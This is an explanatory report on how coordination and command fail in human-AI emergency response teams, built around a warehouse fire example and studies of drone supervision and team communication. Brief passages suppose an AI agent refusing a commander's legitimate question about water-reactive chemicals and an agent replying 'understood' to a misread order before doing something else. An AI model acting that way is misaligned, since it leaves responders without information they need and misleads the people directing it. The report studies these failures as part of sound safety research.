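# Coordination and command failures in human-AI teams during live incidents

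## What is a mixed human-AI response team, and how can its coordination or command fail?

A mixed human-AI response team is a group of people and machines that respond together to an emergency as it happens. Air-defence crews, fire services and the engineers who keep computer networks running all work in such teams. The machines detect and identify things, recommend actions and sometimes carry them out. A team can fail because a part breaks. It can also fail when every part works, because the members get in one another's way or nobody knows who has the final say.

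A warehouse catches fire at night. The incident commander, the officer with overall authority over the response, is in the street. One crew goes in from the north to look for a missing watchman, and another goes in from the south with a hose. A drone above the building sends a heat map to the commander's tablet. Software in a regional control room decides which vehicles to send and by which road. The building's own system closes steel doors between the storage bays when smoke reaches them.

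This is a live incident, an emergency still unfolding in which a late decision can do as much harm as a wrong one. The drone, the dispatch software and the door controller are all automated systems because each carries out part of the response itself. The door controller follows fixed rules. The drone detects flames and people with a learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples. For each warm object, it keeps a track, a running record of the object's position, movement and the identity the software has assigned to it. The dispatch software is an AI agent, which also uses a learned model but chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It checks which engines are free, picks a route, alerts the station and changes the plan when a road closes.

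The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force's research laboratory, counts a machine as a team member if its work and the work of the others depend on each other and if it acts with some autonomy. A soldier's gun, helmet and map do not qualify, however much the soldier relies on them. People who each report to the same officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates. He doubts that designers can deliver what the word promises, and prefers names such as "supertool" that present the machine as serving people's goals. The report grants that AI systems fell well short of good teammates, but it keeps the word and denies that membership implies equal authority. Its example is the response to the collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, where soldiers and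 police worked with search dogs and drones that could contribute without searching as a person would. People processed the drones' output by hand after each flight.

The committee's position is more convincing for emergencies, if only because a steel door changes where a crew can walk, whatever anyone calls it. Simple machines can also be autonomous. The committee judges autonomy by whom a machine is independent of and what it can do independently, so a spacecraft part that shuts itself down when it detects certain conditions has high autonomy for that one act. By this measure, the door controller is one of the most autonomous machines at the fire, even though it is the simplest.

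### Who commands, and who depends on whom

American responders work under the Incident Command System, a standard way of organising emergency response. *Lesson 2 Overview*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists the system's 14 management characteristics. One is unity of command, which means that each responder takes orders from a single superior. Another is transfer of command, in which one commander hands authority to another. In a good handover, the outgoing commander also tells the new one what has happened so far and what is already under way.

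These rules suit people, but at the warehouse unity of command covers only some of the automated systems. Both crews take orders from the commander, while the door controller is triggered by its smoke detectors and the dispatch agent takes instructions from a control room miles away.

That would matter little if the members could work side by side without affecting one another. They cannot. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, call work joint only when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Army units that follow a common timetable with no further contact fail this test. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow a finer scale of interdependence from the psychology of teams:

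- Pooled: each member contributes without interacting with the rest.
- Sequential: one must act before another can.
- Reciprocal: two members go back and forth.
- Intensive: everyone interacts at once.

The drone's map and the commander's decision form a sequence, because the drone makes the map and the commander then uses it to decide. The crews and the doors are an intensive case, because an open door feeds air to the fire that the hose crew is fighting, while a closed door cuts off the search crew's way out.

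According to Klein and colleagues, this sort of coordination requires team members to be able to predict one another, share enough knowledge, and redirect one another when conditions change. At the fire, anyone who has read the manual can predict the door controller, but the commander cannot redirect it. She could redirect the dispatch agent with a sentence if she had the authority, but she would find it harder to predict.

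### What members can assume, and what they can see coming

This shared knowledge is called common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. The paper is about ordinary conversation, and its main point is that saying something does not by itself add it to the common ground. The listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without hearing the words, may have heard without understanding, or may have understood. Silence is consistent with all four, so speakers look for positive evidence, such as an acknowledgement, a relevant reply or continued attention, until both sides believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. A commander who radios that the roof is sagging and hears nothing back cannot tell which crews know.

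Klein and colleagues describe a misunderstanding in which one person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person does not know that he should know it, so he does not ask, and the first takes the absence of a question as proof that all is well. In their example, an airline dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead of a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, agreed a new route with the captain and cleared it with air traffic control. He then turned to the thirty or so other flights in his charge. When the next control centre took over the aircraft, it rejected the new route and restored the old one. The captain accepted, supposing that this controller knew about the storms, but the controller lacked full weather data for the area. The aircraft was trapped south of the storms, circled until fuel ran low and then flew through the weather to land. As told, the misunderstanding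 involved no automated system and arose at a handover.

Unlike a human teammate, a door controller has no beliefs about what the crew knows. The crew needs to understand which data reach the controller and what it does with them. Firefighters in a building full of sensors might well assume that the system can tell where they are, even if it has only smoke detectors and does not prompt them for their location. It is worse when a team member drops out without notice. Klein and colleagues treat the duty to announce one's departure as part of the basic agreement behind any joint work. If a drone's link fails while the tablet goes on showing the last map, the drone has dropped out of the team without the crew being told.

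Situation awareness concerns the incident itself, whereas common ground concerns what members may take for granted about each other. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Mica Endsley's standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The commander may perceive that bay four is hot, understand that the fire has reached the racking, and project that smoke will make the door behind the search crew close in about two minutes. She can fail at any level. If the map is frozen, she never perceives the heat. If she doesn't know how the doors work, she can perceive the heat and understand where the fire has spread but still not foresee the door closing.

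A team acts on a common picture, the account of the incident that its members share on screens and in speech. Researchers disagree about whether all members need the same picture or each needs only the part relevant to their role.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

Most of the well-documented failures involve automation that follows fixed rules, so their relevance here depends on how far their lessons apply to learned models and agents. The National Academies committee thinks that the known troubles with automation all extend to AI. Its list includes operators who misunderstand what the machine is doing, operators who notice problems late because they have been watching instead of working, and manual skills that fade. It also includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to report. The committee's view is a judgement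 and not the result of a head-to-head experiment, but there is a decent reason for it, because these weaknesses belong to the people who watch the machine, who have not changed.

Three properties of the machines plausibly carry over as well: speed, opacity and silent degradation. A door shuts in seconds, and an agent can dispatch five vehicles before the commander has read the first message. Opacity probably gets worse. Even experienced operators often misread rule-based automation, and nobody can easily inspect the features and logic behind a learned model's answer. Software outside the conditions it was written or trained for may also keep producing output that looks normal. The committee calls the underlying weakness brittleness. It also expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future, but a forecast from 2022 is a poor guide to what current agents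 can do.

Other properties of agents have no real counterpart in a door controller. Lou and colleagues, in a conceptual commentary on one person working with one agent, describe three sources of uncertainty:

- The course of action is open-ended. The agent picks intermediate steps, uses tools and replans as it goes, so nobody can list in advance what it will do.
- The output is fluent, and fluency is weak evidence of truth. A tidy explanation of why the tanker should go south may rest on very little.
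- The agent itself can change between incidents. A model update, a new safety policy, wider access to tools or an accumulated memory may alter its behaviour, sometimes without the users' knowledge.

Refusals also belong on this list. If the commander asks the agent which chemicals in the warehouse react violently with water, the agent may refuse to answer if its developer trained the model to withhold information about dangerous reactions. Drills built around older automation don't prepare a crew for this, because equipment such as a door controller can jam but can't refuse a request.

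In a joint rehearsal, the people and automated systems that will respond together work through a simulated incident. This is one of the few remedies that rule-based systems allow, because an engineer can write down everything the door controller will ever do and the crews can practise around it. Changes to an agent between incidents weaken this remedy. A rehearsal in March is less informative about the agent if the developer replaced the model in May.

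### Faults, and failures that need no fault

A component fault occurs when one part fails to do what its maker intended. In a coordination failure, team members act on incompatible information, plans or timing, though each may be working as designed. In a command failure, authority is unclear or contradictory, nobody exercises it in time, or a member does not obey it. A friendly-fire-type failure occurs when a response team harms its own people, equipment or working capacity because it mistakes them for a threat or a fault.

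If the drone's heat sensor fails and the tablet displays a warning, the commander goes back to asking the crews what they can see, and the failure is only a component fault. If the tablet instead shows no warning and a cool floor in bay four, the commander sends the search crew there. The hose crew next door can see the wall blistering but doesn't report it because it assumes the heat is on her map. The same sensor fault now causes harm through a coordination failure, because two members of the team hold incompatible information and neither finds out. A new sensor would have prevented this accident, but the team would still be just as vulnerable to the next bad reading.

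**Two correct systems with conflicting plans.** The door controller closes the south doors to cut off the fire's air, while the dispatch agent sends the tanker to the south gate, the one nearest the heat. Both choices are sensible and an inspection would find no defect in either system, yet the tanker is stuck outside a steel door while the crews inside run short of water. FEMA's doctrine document, *Incident Management and Support Keystone* (2011), allows only one action plan for each incident, drawn up only at the incident level. In practice, the door schedule that an installer set years ago and the route that an agent computed in another town act as second and third plans.

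So far this is a coordination failure. It becomes a command failure if the commander orders the tanker north and the agent accepts instructions only from the control room, where the operator on duty believes the decision is hers.

If a controller closes a door on a crew because smoke reached a detector, as its rules require, the result is another coordination failure rather than friendly fire. No person or system mistook the crew for something else. The controller acted on data that did not include the crew, while the commander's plan had people beyond the door.

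A mixed human-AI team can trap its own members if it mistakes them for the threat. On a thermal image, four crew members in hot gear moving along a corridor can resemble spreading fire. If a drone's model labels their track as fire, and that label triggers the door controller, the door can shut and trap them. The same kind of failure would occur if the controller registered a wedge the crew had left under the door as a jam and forced the door shut, though the team would then have misidentified a fault rather than a threat.

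Identification is the key step here. Armed forces support it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a valid code. Firefighters could carry tags that work in a similar way, but a firefighter whose tag had a flat battery would then be mistaken for a stranger.

A single incident can belong to two or all three of these classes, because "friendly-fire-type" describes what happened and to whom, while "coordination" and "command" describe how it came about. Suppose a controller closes a door because of a mistaken identity. If it was working in veto mode, where it acts unless a person stops it in time (in approval mode it would wait for consent), and nobody had settled whether the commander or the building's owner had the authority to stop it, then the incident is also a command failure.

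### Which teams researchers have studied

Experiments on human-AI teams have become much more common in recent years, but few have studied a team like the one at the warehouse. Hughes and Habli searched three databases for experimental papers dated before April 2025 and analysed 53 of them, which contained 54 studies. They sorted the teams by how the work depended on the members, whether roles were interchangeable, who led and how information flowed. Five types of team appeared in at least three studies each.

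| Team type in Hughes and Habli | Members | Interdependence | Leadership | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | Sequential | One designated leader | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Intensive | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | One designated leader | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI, same role | Reciprocal | Shared | 4 |
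| Group equanimity | Three or more, same role | Intensive | Shared | 3 |

One person worked with one AI in 34 of the papers, two people worked with one AI in seven, and one person worked with two AIs in six. No team in the sample had several people and several AIs, although that is the usual arrangement at a serious fire. The goal was to win a game in 20 papers, disaster response in five, and security in another five.

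Evidence on leadership is also thin. An incident needs a designated commander and intensive interdependence at the same time. The review coded only one study as having both, a simulation in which one person taught five drones how to move. No study had a leader outside the team, as the control room is when it directs the dispatch agent. Hughes and Habli warn that findings are unlikely to transfer between types of team. For example, findings about two players sharing the lead in a football game with cars may be of little use for understanding a team with one person in charge.

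The review included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it will have missed work that uses related terms such as "human-autonomy teaming". Only one of its two authors coded the papers. The review also applies the term "human-AI team" loosely. If the AI had to have unique capabilities and be perceived as a teammate, 25 of the 54 studies would be excluded, including all those in the "AI assistant" group.

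## How many automated systems can one person direct during an incident?

The commander at the warehouse has to keep track of two crews, a drone, a dispatch agent and a door controller, five in all. In emergency services, span of control is the number of people or resources that one supervisor can manage effectively. FEMA's *ICS Principle*, a training page on the Incident Command System, puts it at three to seven people. Fewer than three is generally inefficient, and more than seven is generally too many. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, part of the training for the wider National Incident Management System, gives five as the optimum. FEMA calls this only a guideline, because the right number depends on the type of incident, the task, the hazards and the distances between people. An older lesson, *Command and Management Under NIMS*, allows exceptions for lower-risk work or where crews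 are close together.

By that count she has the ideal number, but the figure comes from experience of supervising people, who do a good deal of the supervising themselves. A crew leader who finds a staircase blocked looks for another, keeps the crew safe in the meantime and radios if the change matters to anyone else. Machines also vary far more than crew leaders in how much attention they need. The door controller needs none of the commander's attention for years and then all of it when it shuts the wrong door, while a drone steered by hand needs it continuously.

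The usual remedy for an overloaded supervisor doesn't work for automated systems either. FEMA advises appointing subordinate supervisors or redistributing the subordinates. A commander with nine crews can put two of the crew leaders in charge of the rest, but she can't appoint a drone to supervise other drones.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers start from how much attention each machine needs. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard, which includes working out what is wrong and deciding what to do. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, divide the interaction time by the sum of the two to get the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up. Turned upside down, that fraction gives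 the fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot the operator is handling while the others run by themselves. A car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one.

In a hypothetical case, a drone can search for 240 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and each instruction takes the operator 40 seconds. The estimate is 240 / 40 + 1 = 7 drones. Instructing all seven takes her 280 seconds, so she returns to the first just as it needs a new instruction.

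Neither time is easy to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were much longer than the neglect times they saw in use. Video showed operators spotting dead ends and stepping in before the robot got stuck. Operators also set short goals because they didn't trust the robot with long ones. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command.

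Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood split it into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. An interaction time of 40 seconds measured with two drones may therefore be too low an estimate for seven.

Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. In Olsen and Goodrich's simple robot world, a robot stops sooner when there are more obstacles, and at a fire the obstacles increase as the incident gets worse. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, which doesn't help if the robot has to reach someone quickly.

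### Adding the time machines spend waiting

A machine that needs help doesn't always get it at once. The operator may be busy with another machine, or may not have noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on uncrewed aircraft, add both kinds of delay to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

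Waiting time here is the sum of waits in the queue and waits caused by lost situation awareness. The time the operator spends thinking about a problem after turning to it already counts as interaction time. In the invented case, 40 seconds of waiting cuts the estimate from seven to four (240 / 80 + 1 = 4).

Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles one person could control. It counts queueing somewhat too heavily, because the operator is working on another drone while one waits its turn, so the team as a whole doesn't lose that time. The team does lose time when a drone waits because nobody has noticed a fault. Both kinds of waiting also depend on how many vehicles the operator already has, so a waiting time measured with four aircraft is a poor guide to the waiting time with eight.

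Their experiment suggests that unnoticed faults matter more than queues. Twelve people, nine of them officer trainees or serving officers, each supervised four simulated aircraft on missions against enemy air defences. None had operational experience with uncrewed aircraft. Each flew two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. The automation followed programmed rules and came in four versions, with three people on each:

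- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and advice on how to avoid them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Adding the measured waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version. Lost situation awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Cummings and Mitchell recorded it whenever an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing. They measured activity by mouse clicks, so they may have counted some silent thinking as inattention. Even so, operators forgot to fire at targets, left aircraft circling and let them fly into danger zones.

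Even with automatic firing, predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent. The version that warned of busy periods backfired because its users became absorbed in rearranging the schedule to avoid forecast problems and lost track of the aircraft in front of them. The recommended change sometimes fixed one conflict but created another. The paper acknowledges that these comparisons are fragile because only three people used each version. The simulation also compressed missions of several hours into 30 minutes. Still, any commander whose screen offers a plan to improve could plausibly become fixated on it in the same way.

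### Why an average hides a burst

Suppose the operator now has four drones, which is below the simple estimate of seven and equal to the corrected figure. Hot smoke reaches all of them at once. Each needs 40 seconds of her attention, and she will lose any drone she hasn't finished with after 90 seconds. She finishes with the first after 40 seconds and the second after 80, but the third would take until 120 and the fourth until 160, so she loses both.

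Her average workload would not have predicted this. Four drones that each need 40 seconds of her attention in every 280 take up 160 seconds, or 57 per cent of her time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance suffered once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time, so she would seem to have time to spare. If the same calls came 70 seconds apart, she would deal with each in 40 seconds and have 30 seconds free before the next.

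The two cases have the same neglect time and interaction time, and differ only in the spacing of the calls. The waiting-time correction only partly accounts for that difference. In the burst, the drones wait 0, 40, 80 and 120 seconds before she turns to them, an average of 60. With that average, the corrected formula gives 3.4 drones, yet she saves only two. The average wait doesn't account for the deadline, and helping one drone immediately doesn't give the last one more time.

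When several drones need help at once, dividing the deadline by the interaction time gives a more useful estimate of how many one operator can handle. With a 90-second deadline and 40 seconds per drone, she can finish two. To save all four, she would have to spend no more than 22.5 seconds on each, or the deadline would have to be at least 160 seconds.

### What happens when people supervise several aircraft

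Experiments have not established a single limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one operator controlled one to 12 aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were. Other researchers have found that performance suffers with three or more. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) chose four aircraft for *Teammates Instead of Tools* partly because of that finding, since they wanted a task hard enough to show differences between levels of automation.

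They analysed 41 adults with an average age of 24, more than half of whom had never used a drone. In each five-minute mission the aircraft flew themselves over a simulated desert and photographed soldiers. The participants had to make sure that every soldier had the right label (friendly, enemy or neutral) and then choose a road without enemies for a convoy. Everyone worked at all four levels of automation. The researchers had planned the aircraft's mistakes in advance, so this was not a test of a real learned model. Rebensky and colleagues reported these averages, along with the number of participants who chose the wrong road:

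| Level | What the aircraft did | Correct targets | Distress score | Workload score | Wrong road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Found soldiers | 84.3% | 10.1 | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | Also suggested a label | 85.0% | 10.6 | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | Filled in the label for the person to confirm | 89.1% | 7.4 | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | Labelled the soldier, leaving the person free to correct it | 88.5% | 8.0 | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

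Advice did not significantly improve accuracy, stress or workload compared with manual work, because people still had to examine each picture and choose a label. The two higher levels did better on all three measures. But participants left more wrong labels uncorrected at the veto level than at any other, and they found fewer of the soldiers that the aircraft had missed than when they labelled manually. Rebensky and colleagues' veto level was also more lenient than a true veto mode, since the person could correct a label after the aircraft had filed it.

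Although the workload score favors the veto level, the uncorrected mistakes are a reason not to choose it or to use the lower workload to add a fifth aircraft. The road choices also suggest this, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence. The missions lasted only five minutes, so they can't show what happens to attention in the third hour of a fire.

The researchers excluded eight people from the analysis, six of whom were outliers on trust, measured by questionnaire and by how many photographs they took themselves. In a real control room, an operator who trusts the machines far too much or far too little would still be working.

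### One supervisor for several wildfire drones

Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues report in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, a NASA-led study, that flying small drones over a wildfire currently requires a team of operators. The plan is for one person to supervise several drones. More drones could watch a fire continuously and in poor visibility, without putting more pilots at risk. Aviation accidents tied with medical emergencies as the leading cause of death among American wildland firefighters in 2022.

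Replacing four drone teams with one multi-drone supervisor would reduce an air operations officer's subordinates from four to one, but the aircraft would still need the attention that four teams gave them. When a team has a single aircraft, someone's whole job is to notice problems such as a draining battery. A supervisor with four aircraft has to watch each battery while also monitoring the other three aircraft and the map of the fire, and when faults occur at the same time, some have to wait.

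In the NASA-led simulation, ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a fire and the strips that bulldozers had cleared to stop it. Each trial lasted 15 minutes and included one of two problems: either one drone's battery began to drain abnormally fast, or a change in the weather cut visibility for all four drones. The pilots flew both kinds of trial with and without an assistant program that displayed a risk score, sent chat messages and recommended a response.

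Without the assistant, only two of the ten pilots acted on the battery fault, and only one of those two also reassigned the drone's unfinished route. Five acted on the weather. With the assistant, all ten acted on both, and they took about 34 seconds on average to respond to the weather, compared with 67 seconds for the five who responded without it.

The questionnaire ratings reflected little of this, even though eight pilots had missed a failing aircraft. Situation awareness averaged 27.3 with the assistant and 27.4 without it, on a scale with a maximum of 46, and workload ratings were low throughout. An agency could badly misjudge how many drones to give each supervisor if it decided by asking supervisors how they were coping.

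The result is weaker evidence for the assistant than it appears, because Dulchinos and colleagues scripted both the changes in risk and the messages about them. The program never had to detect a fault in messy data, and it raised no false alarms. The study shows that a timely and correct prompt helps a person watching four uneventful flights. Pilots might behave quite differently with a learned model that missed one fault in ten or raised two false alarms an hour. The pilots in the study also had no ground crews asking for images and no helicopters sharing the airspace. The absence of helicopters matters because American wildfire agencies class small drones as an airspace hazard, and a drone that drifts unnoticed endangers nearby crewed aircraft as well as its own mission.

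### Does more autonomy raise the limit?

In the formula, more automation lets one person direct more systems. A drone that can fly around a tree by itself has a longer neglect time, and Olsen and Wood expect smarter robots to shorten interaction time as well by solving some of their own problems. The experiments offer some support for this. The version with automatic firing lost the least predicted capacity of the four that Cummings and Mitchell tested, and workload fell at the higher levels of automation in the 2022 study.

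Automation tends to handle the easy problems and leave the unusual ones to an operator who has had little reason to follow events closely. Brittle systems can also fail abruptly, as Dulchinos and colleagues point out, and the operator may then struggle to understand what has happened. Suppose better software raises the drones' neglect time from 240 to 720 seconds, but each remaining problem takes 120 seconds to understand and resolve instead of 40. The fan-out is still 720 / 120 + 1 = 7. But with a 90-second deadline, the operator would now be too late even for the first drone.

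The remaining calls are also likely to come at the same time. Drones with identical hardware and software have the same weaknesses, and smoke, a lost radio link or a change in the wind can reach all of them within seconds. An average over many quiet hours will include few of these moments, which are when the team most needs its supervisor.

When several systems have a problem with the same cause, one person can sometimes deal with them all at once. In the NASA-led simulation, the pilots could respond to bad weather by sending all four drones home with one command, so four problems took little more effort than one. That works if the same response is right for every aircraft. Recalling all the drones also leaves the crews on the ground without a view of the fire, so the commander needs to know before the supervisor gives the order.

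Recent proposals would let the division of labour change during the incident. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) recommend that urgent tasks go straight to people while automation handles routine ones, and that teams forecast and prepare for peaks in workload. Their guidelines come from a literature review and two expert workshops, not from a new experiment. Reassigning tasks seems sensible if someone is free to take them when the peak comes. Forecasting is less certain to help, given the results for people in the 2008 experiment who had a forecast of their own busy periods.

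*Designing better human-machine teams* is the research institute SRI's account of its own project. In it, SRI computer scientist Aswin Raghavan says that developers often plan only to detect a machine's failure and "assume that there is a human on hand to help". His team uses language models and simulation to design whole human-machine teams, including who does what when a member fails. The account gives no figures on whether those teams perform better. Raghavan also says that there is very little work on several people controlling several agents, the same gap that Hughes and Habli found in their sample.

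The formula has a more basic limitation in the warehouse case. Cummings and Mitchell built their version for identical vehicles that work independently, and the drone, the dispatch agent and the door controller are neither identical nor independent. The agent's neglect time, the period for which it can safely be ignored, may also be impossible to measure in advance, because its output can look the same after that period ends. A robot that stops at a tree is visibly no longer doing useful work, but an agent that is sending engines down a flooded road keeps issuing clear orders.

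Until someone can measure that, a commander can at least ask what each machine does while it waits for her instructions. If the four drones in the burst could hover safely for three minutes, she would reach all of them in time. A door closing on a crew has no safe way to wait unless its installer provided one.

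## How do people and automated teammates keep each other informed, and what happens when one fails?

A supervisor watching four drones alone has to notice every fault herself. In a team, other members can notice some of the faults, but that helps her only if they tell her. Under time pressure, this exchange has five steps. Someone notices a change, tells the person who needs to know, and gets confirmation that the message was received and understood. Someone then acts on it and reports the result, which may itself be a change others need to know about.

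At the warehouse, the drone detects heat in the racking in bay four. The commander radios the hose crew that the racking in bay four is alight and tells them to approach from the east. The crew's leader repeats the message, and the crew turns its hose on the racking. Two minutes later the leader reports that the water isn't reaching the top shelves, and the commander sends for a ladder.

An automated member can break the cycle at any step:

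| Step | How it could break at the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Notice | The drone's model labels the burning racking as a heater and raises no alert |
| Tell the right person | The dispatch agent learns that the tanker is late and informs the control room, but not the commander |
| Confirm receipt | The agent replies "understood" to an order it has misinterpreted |
| Act | The drone flies on before the commander has a usable picture of bay four |
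| Report the result | The door controller reports a door as closed because it sent the command, while a pallet holds the door open |

Broken confirmations and reports are hard to spot because a message still arrives and looks right. An automatic "received" shows only that the order got through. Clark and Brennan argued that a speaker in a conversation needs evidence of being understood. A reply that names the tanker, the gate and the arrival time at least gives the commander something to check against what she meant. An agent could still send that reply and then do something else, so she also needs the report at the end.

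### Telling people before they ask

Team members can pass on information unprompted, which researchers call pushing, or ask for it, which they call pulling. Pulling takes two messages instead of one, and it works only if somebody knows what to ask, which the captain in Klein and colleagues' airline case did not. Pushing avoids that problem but uses up attention, and a drone that reports every warm object will make the one that matters hard to notice. Earlier research on all-human teams found that better teams pushed more relative to pulling when they were busy.

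Researchers at Arizona State University have studied both habits with a simulated reconnaissance aircraft flown by a team of three. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each target, and the pilot operates the controls. The photographer needs a particular speed and altitude for a good picture and has to negotiate them with the pilot. Each sees only part of the information, and they communicate by text chat.

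In the experiment that deals most directly with failure, 22 pairs of people from the university and the surrounding area, with an average age of 23, worked as navigator and photographer. Their pilot was a trained experimenter in another room, but the researchers told them it was an AI agent. The experimenter followed a script based on an earlier synthetic pilot, a program built on a computer model of human thinking. This let the researchers make the "AI" fail on schedule, but the experiment did not include a real automated pilot.

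Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two seven-hour sessions, with 11 to 20 targets per mission. From the second mission onwards, the researchers attached a display failure to one target and a failure by the pilot to another. There were three grades of each:

| Grade | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|
| I | The photographer loses the aircraft's status, including the current and next waypoints | The pilot keeps asking for information that a teammate has already sent |
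| II | The pilot loses the current altitude and speed | The pilot flies on before the photographer has had time to take the picture |
| III | The pilot also loses the time, distance and bearing to the target | The pilot misunderstands and, for example, adjusts the altitude for the wrong target |

Teams could recover from all of these failures by talking. When the pilot's altitude display went blank, the photographer's screen still showed the altitude. When the pilot flew on too early, one of the others had to notice and direct it back. Sending the correct information again was enough to fix the worst misunderstanding. The pilot failures correspond closely to the cycle, since grades I and III leave a message without a proper confirmation and grade II is an action at the wrong time.

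### Which messages went with recovery

The researchers scored each team on its missions, its efficiency at each target and the number of failures it overcame. A statistical procedure then sorted the teams into eight high performers, seven medium and seven low. Two experimenters coded the chat. Status updates, suggestions and plans counted as pushes, while questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests counted as pulls. These are the average rates per minute:

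| Group | Type of message | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Push | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| High | Pull | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Medium | Push | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Medium | Pull | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Low | Push | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Low | Pull | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

Every group communicated more when something broke. The high performers volunteered much more information when the pilot failed than when a display did, whereas the low performers reacted about equally to both. The high performers also asked more questions as failures got harder, although the researchers had expected them to ask fewer. Questions dropped only in missions 4 and 8, when both failures were of the worst grade and teams volunteered the most information. The total number of chat messages did not distinguish the groups.

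Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, a master's thesis that appears to draw on the same ten missions, looked for messages that were new to the team, either in content or in who wrote to whom. High-performing teams sent more of these than the middle group, and teams generally sent more when a mission brought a new kind of fault. This may be because a failure cuts off the usual source of information, so that a pilot, for example, has to think of asking the photographer for an altitude reading for the first time.

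These findings don't show that pushing information caused the recoveries. Better teams may have had more time to type, and every failure needed a message to fix it, so the link between pushing and recovery is partly built into the task. The groups also reflect overall performance, and recovery was only one component of that. Experiments that compare kinds of training could test whether instructors can teach the habit.

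Lematta summarises an earlier comparison that used a synthetic pilot without this schedule of failures. Over five missions, all-human teams with an experienced pilot did best. Novice all-human teams and teams with the synthetic pilot did worse, with no significant difference between the two. The synthetic-pilot teams tended to request information instead of offering it. The synthetic pilot did not anticipate what its teammates needed, and they seemed to stop anticipating what it needed. If that carries over to emergencies, a machine that only answers questions could lead its human teammates to volunteer less information too.

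The basic setup resembles a real incident, with separate roles, partial information and too little time (some teams could not process all their targets even without failures). The comparison is weakest for the scripted pilot, which recovered once someone sent the right message. A language-model agent might acknowledge the navigator's correction and still repeat the mistake. Team members also had up to 14 hours to get used to each other, and they sent more information without being asked as the missions went on. A fire crew working with an unfamiliar agent would not have had that practice.

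### Did software advisers raise team scores?

Software could watch a team and prompt its members when they don't tell each other enough. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in its Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme. One experiment with 64 teams examined whether programs could infer what each member knew and predict what they would do. In the next experiment, Study 3, the programs could give advice.

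The teams carried out a search-and-rescue mission in the video game Minecraft, according to *TRIBE* (2026), a later analysis of their conversations. An engineer, a medic and a transporter worked together through two trials, each with two minutes of planning and 15 of play, and their score depended on the number of rescues. The eight conditions were six different AI advisers, a human adviser and no adviser. The advice arrived through the game's chat, according to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a review of research testbeds.

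*Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, a dataset description by Huang, Freeman and colleagues, lists the automated advisers' aims as better motivation, better synchronisation and a higher game score. The advisers could also withhold advice. They relied on other programs to measure the team from surveys and the players' behaviour, so an adviser could give poor advice because one of those programs had measured the team wrongly.

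It is unclear whether the advice raised scores. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports only "some evidence" that such advisers improve team performance in the simulated rescues. It also reports negative outcomes from the way they delivered advice and tried to motivate people. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* looks for features of the advice that may help or inhibit teamwork. In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), Fouse, a project researcher, calls the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "a bit limited". This evidence is too weak for an emergency service to count on better team performance.

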